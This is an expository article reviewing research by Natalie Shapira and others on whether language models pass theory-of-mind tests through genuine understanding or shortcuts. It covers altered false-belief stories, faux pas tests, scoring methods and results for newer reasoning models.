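# Natalie Shapira on what stress tests show about AI minds and evaluation

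## Early claims that language models understand minds, and the 2023 stress test

Natalie Shapira researches natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. She worked first at Bar-Ilan University in Israel and later at Northeastern University in the United States. In 2023 she led a study of whether language models that pass psychological tests of social understanding do so because they have that understanding.

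Psychologists call this kind of understanding theory of mind. It is the ability to work out what others believe, want, know or feel, and to recognise that this may differ from one's own view. Since nobody can observe a belief, psychologists test for this ability with short stories. In the best-known example, the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to her own box. The examinee then says where Sally will look for the marble, where it really is, and where it was at the beginning. Sally will look in the basket, because she didn't see Anne move the marble. An examinee who considers only where the marble is now will say the box. Tests like this, in which a character misses a change and the examinee must say what that character believes, are called false-belief tests. A harder "second-order" question asks where Anne thinks Sally will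 look. In another version, a crayon box turns out to hold sweets, and the examinee predicts what a newcomer will expect to find in it.

The faux pas test is meant for somewhat older children. In one story, a guest tells the hosts that they like all cakes except apple pie, not knowing that the hosts have just baked one. After each story, the child is asked whether anyone said something they should not have said, what it was, a factual question about the plot, and whether the speaker knew the awkward fact. A story scores a point only if all four answers are right. Children aged nine to eleven score 8.2 out of ten on average. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?*, Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg (2023) used this figure from the clinical literature for comparison.

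The worry about giving such tests to machines goes back to Clever Hans, a horse famous in Germany in the early 1900s for tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or was out of his sight. Hans was reading small, unintended movements that told him when to stop tapping. In machine learning, his name now stands for success by shortcut, where a model uses a surface pattern to answer familiar questions correctly without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* applied the name to BERT, an earlier language model that had scored 77% on a test of argument comprehension. The researchers who obtained that score had found it too good to trust.

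### The dispute of early 2023

At the end of 2022, the published evidence was mostly discouraging. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on two sets of questions: SocialIQa, about people's motives and reactions in everyday scenes, and ToMi, about a large number of computer-generated variations on the Sally–Anne story. GPT-3 struggled on both, and its best score on SocialIQa was 55%, more than 30 percentage points below people's.

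A few months later, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reported very different results. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, had research assistants who did not know his hypothesis write 40 new stories, 20 about misleading containers and 20 about moved objects, so that the stories could not have been in a model's training data. In one, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, cannot see inside, and reads the label. GPT-3.5 then completed sentences about the bag and about Sam. After "She believes that the bag is full of", it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. Kosinski worried that the word "believes" might itself hint at a mistake, so he added a sentence without it, about what Sam loves eating and why she is delighted to have found the bag. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 82%.

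Kosinski also tried to rule out cruder shortcuts. The popcorn story uses "popcorn" and "chocolate" equally often. He also shuffled the words of two sample stories 10,000 times each, and GPT-3.5 then produced the right pattern of answers in only 3% and 11% of cases, below what guessing would give. He counted a story as solved only if the model correctly completed three sentences in the original and the same three in a mirror-image version with the contents or locations swapped. By that standard, the January 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 70% of the stories, which he likened to the performance of seven-year-olds, and GPT-3.5, from November 2022, solved 93%, like nine-year-olds. The comparisons with children were never very firm, and in the March revision of the paper he lowered GPT-3.5 to 90% and the level of seven-year-olds. He also added the newly released GPT-4, at 95%.

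Kosinski concluded that either something like theory of mind had appeared in these models as a by-product of learning language, or the models were exploiting regularities that no psychologist had noticed. In the second case, decades of research using the same tests on people would need re-examining. A Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck was less guarded. Their 2023 paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" credited GPT-4 with "a very advanced theory of mind" (quoted in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, 2025), a conclusion that Shapira and her co-authors say rested on ten examples.

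*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) was the quickest reply, coming from Harvard in the same month as Kosinski's first version. Ullman kept Kosinski's stories and method but changed one detail at a time, so that the character should know the truth or at least have no reason to be fooled. When he made the popcorn bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still completed the sentence about Sam's belief with "chocolate", with 95% probability. It gave the same answer when Sam couldn't read (98%), when a trusted friend had told her beforehand what was in the bag (97%), and when she had filled the bag and written the false label herself (87%).

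GPT-3.5 failed in the same way on altered versions of the moved-object story. In Kosinski's original, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. Ullman changed the story so that both containers were transparent, the cat was on them rather than in them, or Mark phoned John to tell him about the move. Each time, GPT-3.5 gave a probability of 94% or more that John believed the cat was where he had left it. In the oddest result, it gave a 99% probability that Mark, who had moved the cat himself, believed it was still in the basket.

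With the transparent bag, the model correctly completed the sentence about what Sam loves eating with "popcorn", at 58% probability. Ullman had at first reported a failure there too, but traced the discrepancy to a stray double space in his prompt. Such sensitivity to formatting is a reason for caution about the results on both sides of the argument.

Ullman used an analogy to explain why eight hand-picked failures matter even when set against 40 stories. If a machine answers a hundred easy multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should average the results and report 99% success at multiplication, because the failure suggests that the machine never had a general method. Ullman also thought the premise of Kosinski's dilemma was false, because the models did not pass. He added that even a model that did pass would not force the choice, because people judge minds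 by what they know of the process behind an answer as well as by the answer, which is why nobody has to reply to a recorded "have a nice day".

Shapira's first contribution to the dispute used the faux pas test. With Guy Zwirn, a clinical psychologist, and Yoav Goldberg, she gave 14 models the ten clinical faux pas stories and ten harmless control stories. On the open question of whether anyone had said something they should not have, ChatGPT's replies contained the right verdict for 18 of the 20 stories. But all 20 replies also hedged persuasively toward the wrong answer, so a charitable reader could find support for whichever answer was correct. Shapira and colleagues connect this to the "ELIZA effect", the habit of crediting a machine with understanding because its replies sound intelligent, named after a 1960s chatbot.

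They then required short, closed answers to all four questions. The best models, two versions of Google's Flan-T5, got 4 of the 10 faux pas stories fully right, and ChatGPT got 3. Most models did even worse on the harmless stories. The second question asks what the offending remark was, and when there was none, most models either picked a line from the story or made one up. Twenty stories are enough to show that a model performs poorly, as the authors note, but too few to rank one model above another.

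### How the stress test worked

In May 2023 Shapira, Levy and colleagues posted a much larger study, *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2024), which appeared in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference the following March. Two of its eight authors, Sap and Yejin Choi, had also co-written the sceptical GPT-3 paper, so the team was not neutral. Sap's team and Kosinski had each used only two kinds of task, a weakness the new team set out to fix.

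The new study tested 15 models on six tasks. Six of the models were from Google (five sizes of Flan-T5 and the related Flan-UL2), five were Jurassic-2 models from the Israeli company AI21, and four were from OpenAI, up to the March 2023 version of GPT-4. In the main comparison, the models got no worked examples. For each task, the researchers also calculated the score a program would get by always giving the most common answer, which any model with some grasp of the stories should beat.

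| Task | What the questions are about | GPT-4 | Always the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriangleCOPA | Why animated shapes act and feel as they do | 94% | 52% |
| SocialIQa | Motives and reactions in everyday scenes | 79% | 36% |
| ToMi | Where characters will look for moved objects | 70% | 56% |
| Epistemic reasoning | What follows from "John knows that Ann thinks…" | 43% | 63% |
| Altered false-belief stories | Kosinski's stories and variations on them | 75% (57% by story) | 32% (25% by story) |
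| Faux pas stories | Whether a remark hurt, and what the speaker knew | 74% (27% by story) | 55% (30% by story) |

These scores are for 2023 models and don't measure current ones. GPT-4 nearly solved the questions about triangles, but on epistemic reasoning it did worse than a program that always gave the same answer, and none of the 15 models beat that program. Prompting also affected the scores. When the authors told GPT-4 to reason step by step before answering, its SocialIQa score fell from 79% to 72%, while its ToMi score rose from 70% to 73%. Older collections tended to be easier, possibly because models had had more chances to train on them. The authors checked this for SocialIQa by comparing scores on its public test questions with scores on a secret set, and found no significant difference. They called the result inconclusive because a model could still have trained on similar material.

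The fifth task was new and has 183 items, 110 about misleading containers and 73 about moved objects, all based on Kosinski's 40 stories. For the container stories, one author wrote versions in which the label is accurate and the character's belief is therefore true. These matter because every story in Kosinski's first set contained a false belief, so a model following the rule "the character is always wrong" could have scored perfectly. For each original, the team also wrote up to four adversarial examples, which are test items altered so that a shortcut gives the wrong answer while the real ability still gives the right one. They followed Ullman's eight alterations, and a second author checked every item. Ullman had declined to build such a collection because future models would train on it.

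In August 2023, the revised *Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) also added true-belief controls, three for each false-belief story. A model had to answer all four stories correctly, along with their mirror images. GPT-3.5 dropped to 35%, the level Kosinski now gave for three-year-olds, and the January 2022 model dropped from 70% to 10%. GPT-4 held at 90%. The critics had been largely right about the models on which Kosinski first based his claim, but their criticism was harder to apply to GPT-4.

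### The ring, and the stories with one detail changed

Two stories in the paper's appendix illustrate what the authors suspected. In the first, Natalie and Michal (the first names of Shapira and Kosinski) are in a room. Natalie puts a ring in box A and leaves, Michal moves the ring to box B, and Natalie comes back. ChatGPT correctly answered that she would look in box A, and explained that she did not know about the move. In the second story, Natalie stays in the room while Michal moves the ring from box A to box B. This version should be trivial, because Natalie has no false belief and would look in box B. ChatGPT again answered box A, saying that Natalie "did not witness" the move, although the story never says this.

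The authors think the likely cause is exposure to the Sally–Anne test, where the usual answer is the first hiding place. The ring stories illustrate this idea but are not enough to support it alone. The paper itself warns against relying on anecdotes, and its quantitative evidence comes from the altered stories.

On Kosinski's original moved-object stories, GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the questions about what characters believe. It scored 0% when the container was transparent, and also when the object was on the container instead of in it. It scored 83.3% when someone told the character about the move, and 68.8% when the question was about the person who had moved the object. The January 2022 model had scored higher with transparent containers (66.7%), with "on" in place of "in" (71.4%), and on the person who had moved the object (93.8%). As OpenAI's models improved on the original stories, they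 got worse on these three variations, where the original answer no longer applied.

A score of zero on a choice between two places suggests a systematic error more than confusion, since guessing would get about half right. Some of the misses may have been refusals to choose, because the authors mention that GPT-4 tended to give replies such as "both" or "none of the above". The categories are also small. If 20 of the 73 items are Kosinski's originals, each alteration has about 13. To standardize the answer format, the team began each prompt with one solved ToMi item. ToMi consists of Sally–Anne stories, so that item may have nudged the models toward the familiar pattern, though this is conjecture.

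The authors also acknowledge that a wrong answer may come from a poor grasp of physics rather than of minds. A reader who does not know how transparent things work cannot infer that a character looking at a transparent box knows what is in it. The authors respond by pointing to a comparison without trick containers.

### From 87% to 52%

For that comparison they took 30 ToMi stories and reworded the questions as sentences to complete, as in Kosinski's set, so that the question format could not explain a difference in scores. The plots are close to the original Sally–Anne story, but ToMi leaves out some events and repeats others, so in some stories the character sees the object being moved and correctly believes where it is. GPT-4 scored 87% on Kosinski's stories. On the ToMi stories it scored 52% without the second-order questions and 20% with them.

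That drop would mean much less if one figure counted single questions and the other counted whole stories, and the main results don't include the scoring rule. The appendix gives both kinds of score on the ToMi stories for the November 2022 GPT-3.5. Scored by question, the model got 100% on where things really were and 61.6% on first-order beliefs. Scored by story, with credit only when every answer was right, it got 20.6% without second-order questions and 10.3% with them. The main results give that model 21% and 10%, so they must count whole stories. The appendix has no such breakdown for GPT-4, so reading its 52% as a whole-story score is an inference. The figures for the ChatGPT model differ between the main results and the appendix, without explanation.

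Kosinski also used an all-or-nothing rule. When Shapira and colleagues reran his code on GPT-3.5, they got an average of 85% or 87.5%, depending on how they treated one borderline answer. This is lower than the 93% he had reported but agrees with the 87% they list for the same model. Most likely, the team scored both sets the same way and the drop between them is real. If anything, the rule was more lenient for ToMi, whose stories have fewer than six questions each once the second-order ones are removed, compared with six for each of Kosinski's.

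Even with a fair count, the stories differ in quality. ToMi's text is machine-made and clumsy ("The boots is in the bathtub"). *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?* (2025), an audit of SocialIQa, ToMi and the faux pas stories, found flaws in all three and showed that small changes of wording or minor errors could shift a model's score considerably. Flaws in the test may therefore account for some of the missing 35 points. This sensitivity also counts against the models, because a reader who followed the story would not be confused by a grammatical mistake.

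### Scoring by story

The faux pas results depend heavily on whether scores are counted by question or by story. The team used an enlarged set of 44 stories, half of them harmless controls, with four questions each. GPT-4 answered 74% of the questions correctly, the best result of any model, but it answered all four correctly for only 27% of the stories. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 55% by question and 30% by story. GPT-4 therefore did much better than this strategy by question, but got one fewer story fully right, 12 rather than 13.

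GPT-4's 27% is about what one would expect if its four answers to each story were unrelated. The paper does not include this calculation, but a 74% chance on each question, independent of the others, would give four right answers in 0.74⁴ of the stories, or about 30%. The question about the plot is easier than the rest, which lowers the figure to about 28% if GPT-4 never missed it. A child who understands that the guest did not know about the pie can use that to answer all the questions, while a child who misses it will tend to get several wrong. Right answers should therefore cluster within stories and raise the story-level score above 30%, but GPT-4's score was lower than that. Totals alone cannot prove that its answers were unrelated, but they give no sign that a single understanding lay behind all four.

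Luck can also raise the stricter score. The fixed-answer program gets 30% of stories fully right while answering only 55% of questions correctly, presumably because its one set of answers happens to fit about 13 stories exactly.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, which compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people, offers a rival explanation for GPT-4's trouble with faux pas. It attributes the GPT models' failures on the faux pas test to extreme caution about committing to a conclusion, rather than a failure to infer what the speaker knew. That caution may account for part of the 27%, but it explains failures on the stress test less well than failures on open questions, because the stress test paper's sample faux pas prompt allowed only "Yes" or "No" and told the model to give the most probable answer if in doubt.

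## What the authors concluded about benchmarks and understanding

Shapira and colleagues concluded from these results that the models of 2023 had an "enhanced yet limited" theory of mind, which small changes to a story could easily disrupt. They thought Kosinski and the Microsoft team had generalised too far from one aspect of theory of mind and a few examples. Most of their closing discussion is about what a researcher may infer when a model passes or fails a psychological test, and failures turn out to be harder to interpret.

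### What a pass is worth

The authors concluded that solving a theory-of-mind benchmark is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model has theory of mind, because a model can also pass by using a shortcut. This is less of a worry with people, because psychologists have checked that their tests measure what they are supposed to, and there is evidence that a person who passes one theory-of-mind test tends to have the wider ability. Nobody has established this for models, so when a model passes, researchers have to consider explanations they could reasonably ignore if a child passed.

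One could ask why the team used human tests if they don't mean the same thing for models. The authors reply that half of their tests were never meant for people, and that they used the human ones to show how easily small changes disrupt a model's score. That is a fair answer, since a test can expose a shortcut without validly measuring the ability. But it only deals with passes, and if a pass can mean something different for a model than for a person, a failure can too.

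Ullman, whose alterations the team had borrowed, later made a related point with Jennifer Hu and Felix Sosa in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. Psychologists sometimes put a red dot on an animal's forehead and show it a mirror. If the animal touches its own forehead, they conclude that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but it would be silly to conclude that it recognises itself, or that the test is worthless for animals. Hu, Sosa and Ullman therefore distinguish whether a model gives the same answers as people from whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. Most of the favourable studies test whether the answers match, while most studies with altered stories try to test the computation, so both sides may be right about what they measured.

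Kosinski's best evidence that a pass is meaningful came in the final version of his paper, retitled *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. It kept the true-belief controls and all-or-nothing scoring of the August 2023 version, but Kosinski had revised the stories again at the reviewers' request. GPT-4 now solved 75% of the 40 tasks, which he likened to six-year-olds' performance, and GPT-3.5 solved 20%. Because of the controls and scoring, a model that always assumed the character was wrong could not have matched GPT-4's score.

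Kosinski also found that scores on the container tasks and the moved-object tasks correlated at 0.98 across 11 models, and took this as a sign of a single underlying ability. If he is right, a model's success on one task helps predict its success on others. But both tasks are false-belief tests, and the models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, with several scoring zero on everything. Almost any two language tasks would correlate strongly across such a group. In the controls, the character looks inside the container, reads a correct label, learns the truth from somebody or sees the object being moved, or else the object ends up back where it started. None of the controls uses a transparent container, a character who cannot read, or an object placed on a container instead of in it, all of which had given GPT-4 trouble.

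Passing a test can also mean very little. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, James Strachan and colleagues found that Meta's LLaMA2-70B outperformed people on the faux pas test, with perfect scores in all but one run. But every story in that test contains a faux pas, so the correct answer to whether the speaker knew the awkward fact is always no. The team then wrote new stories in three versions. One suggested that the speaker did not know, one suggested that the speaker did, and one gave no indication. LLaMA2 answered the last two versions in much the same way, so its high score on the original test may have come from a tendency to answer that the speaker did not know.

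### Anecdotes and the ELIZA effect

Shapira and colleagues warn about anecdotes because of how companies train chat models. Part of the training rewards text that people rate highly, so a reader impressed by a model's account of Sally's state of mind is responding to a quality that the training selected for. Training also encourages newer models to hedge, as ChatGPT did on the faux pas stories, which strengthens the ELIZA effect because readers can find the right answer somewhere in the reply. The authors therefore want researchers to measure an ability on several large sets of questions, preferably with automatic scoring.

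Kosinski replied that the same rule should apply to failures and complained that Ullman had relied on a few hand-picked examples. This is a reasonable criticism of Ullman's paper, but it does not apply to the 183 items of the stress test.

Automatic scoring has its own drawback, because it can hide why an answer was marked wrong. Strachan and colleagues found this by reading the replies. In one faux pas story, Lisa calls the curtains in Jill's new house horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. Asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 replied that the story did not make this clear. Of 349 replies to questions of this kind, only two stated that the speaker knew. The human scoring rules count "unclear" as wrong, so an automatic score would not have shown whether GPT-4 had made a bad inference or refused to commit to one.

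The team then asked whether the speaker more likely knew or did not know, and GPT-4 got every item right. It also passed the check that LLaMA2 had failed. Its answers changed with the evidence in the story, and when there was no evidence either way, it expressed uncertainty in 42 of 90 replies, compared with 6 and 17 in the other two versions. GPT-4 could apparently work out what the speaker knew but tended not to say so.

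Shapira and colleagues considered whether clearer questions would have produced better scores. They kept the wording used with people because, they wrote, the aim is for models to understand language as well as people do. That standard is sensible for judging how a model performs in ordinary use, but less suitable for finding out whether the model can make the inference at all.

### Does one failure show that the ability is missing?

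The boldest claim in the paper is that a model which fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. As an argument it runs as follows:

1. Anything that has theory of mind in general passes every theory-of-mind task.
2. GPT-4 fails some of these tasks.
3. Therefore GPT-4 does not have theory of mind in general.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and in 2023 nobody disputed that GPT-4 failed some tasks, so the argument depends on the first premise. The authors don't defend that premise, and it is not true of people, who also fail some tasks though nobody would conclude that they lack theory of mind. Nine-to-eleven-year-olds miss almost two in ten faux pas stories. Strachan and colleagues gave altered false-belief stories like Ullman's to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. On the team's new faux pas stories, people failed to recognize in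 about one in six answers that anyone had said something they shouldn't have.

It is easier to defend the weaker premise that people with the ability make mistakes but should not fail simple cases systematically, as GPT-4 did when it scored 0% on moved-object stories with transparent containers. Hu, Sosa and Ullman point out that models did significantly worse than people on the altered stories, even though people were far from perfect. This makes the comparison with people essential, but the stress test did not include one for its altered stories. Hu and her co-authors recommend measuring human performance instead of assuming it would be close to 100%, an assumption Ullman himself made in 2023.

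Kosinski rejects this form of argument. He compares tasks that a model cannot solve to white swans and tasks that it can solve to black swans, and says that no number of white swans proves there are no black ones. This is correct if the claim is that a model has some theory of mind, because failures cannot refute that. But a claim that a model's theory of mind is robust covers ordinary cases in general, so a well-made counterexample does count against it. In their limitations section, Shapira and colleagues state their conclusion in terms of robustness and add that an underlying ability, if there is one, would not contradict it. Their evidence supports this conclusion much better than it supports the claim that models have no theory of mind.

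### Why the altered stories go wrong

Even the claim about robustness holds only if the models failed because of weak theory of mind. The authors concede that some failures may come from a lack of lower-level skills, such as knowing that people can see through glass. Kosinski makes the same point with an intelligence-test question that poor children got wrong because they had never heard of a regatta.

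Pi, Vadaparty, Bergen and Jones (2024) tested this explanation directly in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. They took 14 of the stress test's stories about transparent containers. In one, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam", reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. GPT-4 answered correctly about 20% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The team then wrote versions that each added or changed a few words to spell out one step of the reasoning, and collected 20 answers to every item.

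| What the story says | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| Anna looks at the container after reading the label | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognizes what is inside | 90% |
| She looks at it and recognizes what the label says | 27% |
| She looks at it and visualizes what is inside | 56% |

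Explaining transparency made no difference, so ignorance of how glass or clear plastic works is probably not the main problem. The large improvement came when the story stated that Anna recognized the contents. The last two rows are controls, which suggest that lengthening the story and mentioning a mental state help somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain the jump to 90%. GPT-3.5 improved much less, reaching only 54% with the most helpful wording.

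This result weakens the concession about lower-level skills, at least for these stories. Knowing that people usually recognise what they look at is arguably part of theory of mind, as Pi and colleagues say. They also think the result is evidence against GPT-4 relying purely on a shortcut, because the wordings that helped were no closer to Kosinski's original stories than the ones that didn't. They conclude that GPT-4 was doing something more sophisticated than matching patterns but less robust than what people do, and that failing a test "may not entail" that the capacity is absent. However, the most helpful sentence comes close to telling the model what Anna knows. GPT-4 still has to combine this knowledge with her delight, so the 90% mainly shows that it could use a fact about a character's mind once the story had supplied it.

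Shapira and colleagues suggest other causes unrelated to physics. People seldom write down the obvious, so surprising events are over-represented in the text models learn from. In most of the altered stories, the character is right and nothing surprising happens, which makes the story dull and the continuation unlikely. Companies also train chat models to be cooperative, and a cooperative reader assumes every detail is there for a reason, even a false label that no longer matters.

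An item from the stress test illustrates the problem with details. A hard drive contains audio files but is "confusingly" labelled as containing video files. A newly hired engineer finds it, and her boss tells her to ignore the label. Hu, Sosa and Ullman observe that the word "confusingly" prepares the reader for a confused character before the engineer appears. A child watching the scene acted out with puppets doesn't get this commentary.

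These two causes do not excuse the models equally. A bias toward surprising endings is a shortcut in the authors' sense, since it gives the right answer to standard false-belief stories even if the model doesn't follow what the characters know. But people also treat details as relevant. On some accounts of communication, asking why a writer mentioned something itself requires theory of mind, so a model could be wrong about the engineer partly because it read the narrator too carefully.

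### Familiar stories and hidden training data

The authors call the altered stories adversarial. The stories can also serve as out-of-distribution tests, which use items different in kind from those a model is likely to have seen in training, though the paper does not describe them this way. Training data probably includes many versions of the Sally–Anne story, but far fewer stories with almost the same plot in which nobody is mistaken. A lower score on the altered stories is therefore evidence of how far the apparent ability extends beyond familiar material.

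They are limited, however, because they change one detail and leave the rest alone. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a published reply to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) ask for tasks with "radically different patterns" instead of new names and objects in an old plot. Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommend an example from a benchmark called AGENT. A model might learn from scenes in which a figure crosses a bridge to avoid walking around a pit, and then face scenes in which the figure goes through a hole in a barrier. Both sets of scenes rely on the principle that people prefer the easier route.

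Any such test also loses its value once developers train on it. Hu and her co-authors call this "training away" and compare it to a machine that multiplies by looking up answers in a table. Each time someone finds a problem it cannot do, the owner adds the answer, so the machine makes fewer and fewer mistakes without ever learning to multiply.

Shapira and colleagues also object to Kosinski's claim that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously. They call such claims unfounded, and unfalsifiable without access to the training data. To show that the ability appeared on its own, researchers would have to rule out training on related question sets, online descriptions of the clinical tests, and conversations with users. OpenAI does not publish the data they would need. It did acknowledge that GPT-4 had trained on test data from BIG-bench, a public collection that includes the stress test's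 epistemic reasoning task. GPT-4 scored only 43% on that task, so if those questions were in its training data, they didn't help it much.

Kosinski answers that exposure to somewhat similar material is inevitable and central to his argument. He thinks theory of mind may develop in models because they are trained on so many stories about people with differing beliefs, much as it seems to develop in children. He adds that a model that had memorised old solutions would still need something like theory of mind to adapt them to his controls and mirror images.

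The disagreement is partly about the word "emerge". If it means only that nobody deliberately built the ability in, a model could still learn the ability from novels and conversations, but not from descriptions of the tests or from examples that a company added to improve scores. Pang and colleagues suspect that newer models did learn from such test material because their scores rose so suddenly, but a sudden rise is weak evidence when the training data are secret. Hu, Sosa and Ullman suggest testing part of the question by training models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe", then comparing how well they reason about beliefs.

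### What "neural theory of mind" means

Shapira and colleagues use "neural theory of mind" to mean performance on a set of tasks, and ask readers not to treat the term as a claim about "AI cognition". They say that measuring this performance does not mean they endorse pursuing human-like social intelligence in machines. In a footnote, they leave to philosophers the question of whether language models could develop human-like cognition and theory of mind.

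Kosinski takes that question further, using the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person in a room who answers messages in Chinese by following instructions. He agrees with Searle that this person does not understand Chinese. But he argues that if a tiny room of this kind did the work of each neuron in a copy of a Chinese speaker's brain, the copy as a whole would understand Chinese and have theory of mind. If so, these abilities must appear somewhere between a single room and the complete copy. He leaves readers to decide whether current models have reached that point.

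The authors leave questions about abilities inside the model to others, which does not fit well with their rule about a single failure. If theory of mind is a name for performance across tasks, then a failed task shows, almost by definition, that the performance is not general. Under that definition, it cannot also show that the model lacks some inner ability.

### Building better tests

The authors recommend pairing a hard question with an easy one and giving credit only if the model gets both right, as a story-level score does. Where pairing is difficult, they suggest dividing the questions into groups and judging the difficulty of the whole set by the group with the lowest score. GPT-3.5 answered 70% of the ToMi questions correctly, but only 46% of those about false beliefs, which is close to guessing. The overall score is higher because many of the questions are about where things really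 are. The groups need to be reasonably large, because if a researcher divides a small set into many groups, one of them will have a low score by chance.

The authors also recommend asking models questions in more than one way. On SocialIQa, the November 2022 version of GPT-3.5 scored 55% when the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to the answers, 60% when it chose from a list, and 68% when it reasoned step by step first. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the most effective method may reveal a hidden ability, but they expect a model that really has theory of mind to do well with all of them. The work by Strachan's team is a good reason to report both the best and worst results. The best is stronger evidence of what a model can infer, while the worst is a better guide to how far anyone can rely on it.

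The authors want future benchmarks designed for language models from the start, instead of tests borrowed from clinical practice. Hu, Sosa and Ullman agree that borrowed tests cause problems, but they are also wary of making tests ever more adversarial, because harder stories demand more memory, vocabulary and knowledge of the physical world. They ask researchers to state these demands, add control questions that measure them separately, and use models that are no longer being updated, preferably open ones. They would keep the strictest adversarial standard for purposes such as checking a product that could harm its users emotionally or physically, where it matters little whether a mistake comes from misunderstanding minds or the physical world.

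## What newer models and their internal workings show

When Shapira and colleagues tested models on the altered stories in 2023, they did not ask them to reason step by step before answering. They thought such prompting might well raise GPT-4's scores on the tasks it did badly on, but they were not trying to get the best possible score. They also warned that it can give away a task's structure, much as Clever Hans's questioners gave away when to stop tapping.

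Today's leading models reason step by step by default. Their developers train them, largely on problems with checkable answers, to write out their reasoning before they reply. This removes much of the objection about hints from the questioner. If a model reasons unprompted and solves a story about a transparent box, the experimenter gave it no hint. The objection still applies to prompts that tell a model to think about what each character knows. A related worry, which the 2023 paper does not raise in this form, is that a model may have learned the structure of these tests in training and reproduce it while reasoning.

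### The altered stories in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 183 altered stories on a current model. The closest substitute is a small experiment by de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They wrote one new story for each of Ullman's eight alterations, since newer models may have trained on the originals, and gave them to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude. They ran Claude both with and without its reasoning. An answer earned one point if both it and the explanation were right, and half a point if it came close or the model corrected itself when asked why. Adding up the scores for each alteration gives these totals:

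| What changes in the story | Four reasoning models (out of 8) | Claude without reasoning (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| The mislabelled box is see-through | 7.5 | 1 |
| The character cannot read | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| A friend has said what is in the box | 7.5 | 2 |
| The character filled and labelled the box | 7 | 1 |
| Someone tells the character about the move | 8 | 1.5 |
| The object moves between see-through containers | 1 | 0 |
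| The object is on the containers, not in them | 0 | 0 |

On this evidence, five of the failures that Ullman found have largely disappeared. The two that remain are on the alterations where GPT-4 scored 0% in 2023. The paper includes a story for the eighth alteration, which asks about the person who moved the object, but reports no results for it.

De Haan and colleagues think the last two stories are hard because they require picturing the scene. The same models coped with a see-through shoe box, but that story includes the words "you can see what is inside". Claude's reasoning suggests another explanation. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while he is out. The flower is in plain view when Adu comes back into the room. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. ChatGPT did nearly the same thing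 with the ring in 2023.

One story per alteration is weak evidence, though, and some of the stories are flawed. In one, a man who cannot read looks at a road sign, and the model must predict which way he will turn, but the story does not give enough information to tell. In the flower story, Adu "doesn't know what happened in the room", which a reader could take to mean that he has not noticed the flower. No people took the test for comparison, although people also fail some stories of this kind.

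A larger set of results points to the same bias. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for a reworded version of ToMi. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high lifted its false-belief score from 62.5% to 99.5% but lowered its true-belief score from 65.5% to 28.5%. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 38.5% on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones. In 2023, GPT-3.5 also found ToMi's false-belief questions harder. Some reasoning models now answer those questions almost perfectly but tend to assume that characters are mistaken when they are not. More reasoning effort does not always make this worse, since it raised o1's true-belief score from 37% to 49%.

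### Longer reasoning and harder tests

In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared nine models on three tests and found no consistent advantage for the reasoning models. On HiToM, where questions nest up to four beliefs inside one another, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest. On the two easier tests, effort made almost no difference. The team also reports that DeepSeek-R1 and a small Qwen model used a new shortcut on HiToM. When given a list of possible answers, their written reasoning showed them looking for the most likely option instead of working through the story, and they did much better without the list.

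Some of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM may be unfinished responses. Where they could, the researchers limited each response to 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or very roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. The model's errors on HiToM cluster at that length. This explanation is an inference from the two figures.

White lies are hard in a different way, because the reader has to recognise both that a statement is false and that the speaker means well. *TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 conversations written around such lies. In one, somebody declines an invitation by claiming to have a reservation that evening. Twelve people answered a sample of the questions and scored above 85% on every type. None of the nine models, which included o1 and DeepSeek-R1, reached 50% when it had to judge whether the statement was true and explain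 why the speaker made it.

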